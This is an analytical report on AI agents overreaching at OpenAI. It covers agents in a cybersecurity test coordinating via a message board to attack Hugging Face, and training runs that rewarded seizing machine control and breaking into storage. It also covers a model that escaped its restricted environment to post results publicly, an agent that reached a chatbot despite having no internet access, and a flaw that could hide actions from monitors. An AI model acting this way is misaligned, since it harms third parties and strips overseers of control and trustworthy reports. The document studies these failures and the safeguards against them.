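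A smaller assignment would have done little to prevent the attack, because the tasks were already small and the agents' aims grew after they met each other. OpenAI found that agents often adopted other agents' goals without questioning them. One agent stopped because it recognised that it had no permission to attack a real company, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Other agents left the board because they considered the attack unethical. They had the same kind of task as the agents that stayed, so the size of the task can't explain the difference.

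Some evidence suggests that limits on time or effort would help. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they did more reasoning, and that some had been allowed far more reasoning than the company's products permit. But agents with impossible tasks also had more cause to keep thinking. To isolate the effect of effort, OpenAI would have to give agents the same tasks with different limits and compare the results separately for solvable and unsolvable tasks.

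### Training that rewarded overreach

Before the attack, OpenAI's training had sometimes encouraged the behaviour that led to it. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular "updated" time, which the site offered no way to set. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Another agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and also received a reward.

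OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that agents probed their surroundings in unauthorised ways more often as one training run went on. Selection at this stage favoured overreach because the reward depended only on the result, not on how the agent achieved it. Qu and colleagues had warned that ordinary tests of coding ability have the same problem. OpenAI adds that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide where cheating begins.

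OpenAI also had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The events that led to the attack on Hugging Face began the next day.

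OpenAI bore all the damage from the failed package service, yet it stopped the tests for only about two days. After the attack on another company became public, it shut down the main model responsible and paused much of its other research. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with the failure in July hadn't understood the significance of the message board. A small private loss may also have mattered less to the company than a public scandal. In either case, developers may not learn much from minor accidents, and Grace's argument depends on them doing so before anything irreversible happens.

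### What OpenAI changed after the attack

The main changes were restrictions on access, more monitoring and additional training.

| Change | Type |
|---|---|
| Stronger isolation for code that models write | Access |
| No direct internet connection for high-risk research | Access |
| Automatic checks on agents' reasoning and actions, with staff on call | Monitoring |
| Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Careful behaviour |
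| Practice at keeping to the original task and permissions | Careful behaviour |

None of these changes makes the agents' assignments smaller or shorter. The training comes closest to narrowing their goals, because a goal's scope includes the means an agent may use. An agent that can succeed by reporting that a task is impossible also has less reason to escalate. But OpenAI wants agents to keep these habits during long jobs, which it has no plan to give up. Its technical report calls the ability to work persistently for long periods "crucial for solving complex tasks".

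OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If running a group of agents costs $1 million, monitoring them adds about $200,000. A developer mainly worried about cost could save some of this money by giving its agents fewer tools and less to do. OpenAI seems to expect its agents' work to be worth the extra cost.

OpenAI also tested how much its usual product safeguards would have helped, using a new evaluation based on ExploitGym. Running the model with the instructions and software of an OpenAI product could reduce its tendency to attack outside systems by more than a factor of 100. The task stayed the same, so this result supports the third view, just as the difference between frameworks in Qu and colleagues' benchmark does. The figure comes from preliminary experiments and describes what can happen, so the usual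 reduction may be smaller. Even a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent set up the main message board.

### A long-running model that kept its job

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, similar problem at OpenAI, involving an internal model that could work without help for very long periods. In one case, the company asked the model to improve a method of training a small language model and to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions called for submitting results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, whereas earlier models had given up.

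OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. This side effect benefited third parties, but OpenAI lost control over its own research. A developer has good reason to prevent this kind of overreach even if it pays for none of the damage its agents do to others.

OpenAI stopped using the model, built new tests from its failures and trained it to remember instructions for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause the work, and gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done. Then it restored limited access. The safeguards were deliberately cautious at first, and OpenAI has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often.

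OpenAI found that its agent was careless, made it more careful and let it resume the work, as the third view predicts. It never announced that it would limit the model to shorter jobs. It is less clear how careful the agent became. OpenAI repeated some earlier tasks with the new safeguards and judged every failure the safeguards missed to be minor. In one of those failures, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on a shared machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

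OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The improved monitoring protected staff who used the long-running model, but the tests in which the attack began had no such monitoring. A company that learns from an accident in one part of its business can therefore still repeat it in another.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

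OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had performed worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

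GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, finds it difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within an agent's permitted scope. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain as saying that "there's a trade-off" for anything involving safety and alignment.

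OpenAI rejected a more persistent model because of how it behaved, before the model could harm any customer. This decision is the most direct evidence that a developer can lose trust in an agent that overreaches. It also shows that developers can select against the wrong behaviour at release, even if training has favoured it.

However, OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the difference between that model and the new one. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, so OpenAI's standard doesn't exclude every model that overreaches. OpenAI was also already under scrutiny for several incidents when it made the decision, and the same test results might have led to a different decision a year earlier.

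OpenAI also did not reject the kind of work GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to do. It planned to find out why the model had become worse at staying within its limits and to keep improving it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The document describes a delay while OpenAI tries to make the model more careful, and includes no plan to give it a less ambitious purpose.

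### When an agent should give up

A simple calculation shows why laziness and overreach are hard to reduce together. Suppose an agent has met an obstacle. With probability q, it can still complete the task legitimately, which is worth v. Otherwise there is no legitimate solution, and if the agent persists, there is a probability r that it breaks a rule and causes damage h. If the developer bears a share φ of the damage, it gains from making the agent persist when

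qv > (1 − q)rφh.

Suppose a completed task is worth $100 and half of the obstacles an agent meets can be overcome legitimately. When an obstacle can't be, one persistent agent in 100 causes $20,000 of damage. Persistence then brings an average benefit of $50 per obstacle and causes an average of $100 of damage. A developer that pays for a fifth of the damage expects to pay $20, so it trains the agent to persist. With these numbers, it would prefer a lazy agent only if it had to pay for more than half of the damage.

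An agent that could tell which tasks were impossible would avoid the choice. It would persist only with the others and earn the same $50 on average without causing the damage. OpenAI's plan to reward agents for recognising broken tasks is an attempt to build such an agent. Improving this ability would help even a developer that bore none of the damage, because its agents would waste less time.

In this model, smaller goals would help only if they were less likely to be impossible or gave agents less opportunity to do harm. ExploitGym shows that a small task can be impossible. An agent with a larger goal may have more legitimate alternatives when one approach fails. An agent asked to improve a company's sales can abandon a plan that isn't working and try another, but an agent that has to retrieve one particular flag has nothing else to try.

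### Pauses in training

OpenAI also interrupted the development of its most advanced models. The table shows the main pauses in reinforcement learning.

| What OpenAI paused | When | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Training of its latest models intended for release | Between the July attack and 18 August | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | On hold on 18 August and still on hold on 26 August | At least eight days |
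| Training and internal use of its most advanced models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |

The September pause followed another very small task, in which an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the agent's search tool found nothing useful, so the agent found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and a person cancelled it about two and a half hours later. OpenAI says it won't resume training that model.

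The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended the pause after it used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this will continue until the company considers its other safeguards adequate.

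Training without the internet severely restricts what OpenAI's agents can access, but they can still practise searching and using websites in an "offline world" of stored web pages that the company built. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, many of the company's recent models are meant to power agents that browse the web and use apps for people. OpenAI therefore still wants agents that can act widely in the world.

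In October, outside investigators METR and Redwood Research also reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. A weakness in monitoring can do more harm if the developer trusts the monitoring enough to give its agents large jobs instead of small ones.

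By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Separately, Rai mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health system database. The number of organisations suggests that agents damaged, or at least interfered with, third parties much more often than the few well-known cases imply. The notifications also show how much these organisations depended on OpenAI to look for incidents and report them. A company that didn't look for them would have faced fewer complaints and had less reason to pause.

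Pauses give rivals time to catch up, the problem Carlsmith and Hendrycks describe. In September, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. If every leading company slowed down, none would lose its position by being careful, but each could still develop agents with goals as broad as it liked.

### What customers have reason to notice

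Customers had little direct reason to leave OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, because it didn't affect their data or the products they used. They may have worried that a similar agent would damage their own systems, or objected to what happened to another company. But a customer who cared only about getting work done could reasonably have attributed the accident to a research test run without the usual safeguards.

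The products OpenAI is developing suggest that it expects customers to want to supervise agents less. GPT-6.1 Astra was designed for complicated tasks that need less human help, and OpenAI treats stopping too early as a fault to correct. These are OpenAI's choices, so they are only indirect evidence of what customers want. However, a company that sells agents has good reason to find out whether unfinished work or unauthorised actions annoy customers more.

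OpenAI also recommends a Codex feature called auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission. The second model can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary tests on records of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. If the feature works as well in ordinary use, customers worried about damage could buy a more careful product and give it longer jobs without spending more time on approvals.

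Inaccurate reports could have the opposite effect. The earlier calculation gave two hours as the best stretch of work between checks, assuming that a person would discover every error at the next handover. If inaccurate reports delay the discovery of half the errors until the following handover, an error wastes a full stretch of work on average instead of half of one, and the best stretch falls to about 1.4 hours. A customer who can't rely on an agent's reports therefore has good reason to give it shorter assignments, even if it makes no more mistakes than before.
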